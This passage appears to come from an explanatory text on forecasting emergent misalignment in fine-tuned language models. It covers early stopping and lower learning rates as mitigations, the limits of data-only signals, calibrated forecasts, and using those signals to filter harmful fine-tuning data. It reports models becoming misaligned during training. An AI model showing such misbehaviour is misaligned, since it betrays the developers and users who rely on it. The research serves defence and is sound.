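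The length of training matters too. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually mastered the intended task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept more than 90% of task performance. Where stopping early was not possible, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

Methods that use only the data and the starting model don't account for training settings. The projection difference and the average activation have the same value whether the developer trains for one pass through the data or ten, and at any learning rate. At best, they can predict the direction in which training will push the model. To predict how far it will move, a forecaster has to calibrate them on earlier runs with similar settings.

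In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and colleagues calibrate their forecasts with a logistic regression. It combines two signals with how often the same kind of misbehaviour occurred in weaker models trained on other datasets, and how often the target model misbehaved before fine-tuning.

They also tested whether the signals help a developer clean up a dataset. In a mixture of harmless and harmful examples, adding the signals to a content classifier helped it detect the harmful ones. It also found some problematic examples that OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data had missed. Using the signals to edit real post-training data often reduced misalignment on a multiple-choice test, but it was unclear whether the models' actual behaviour improved.
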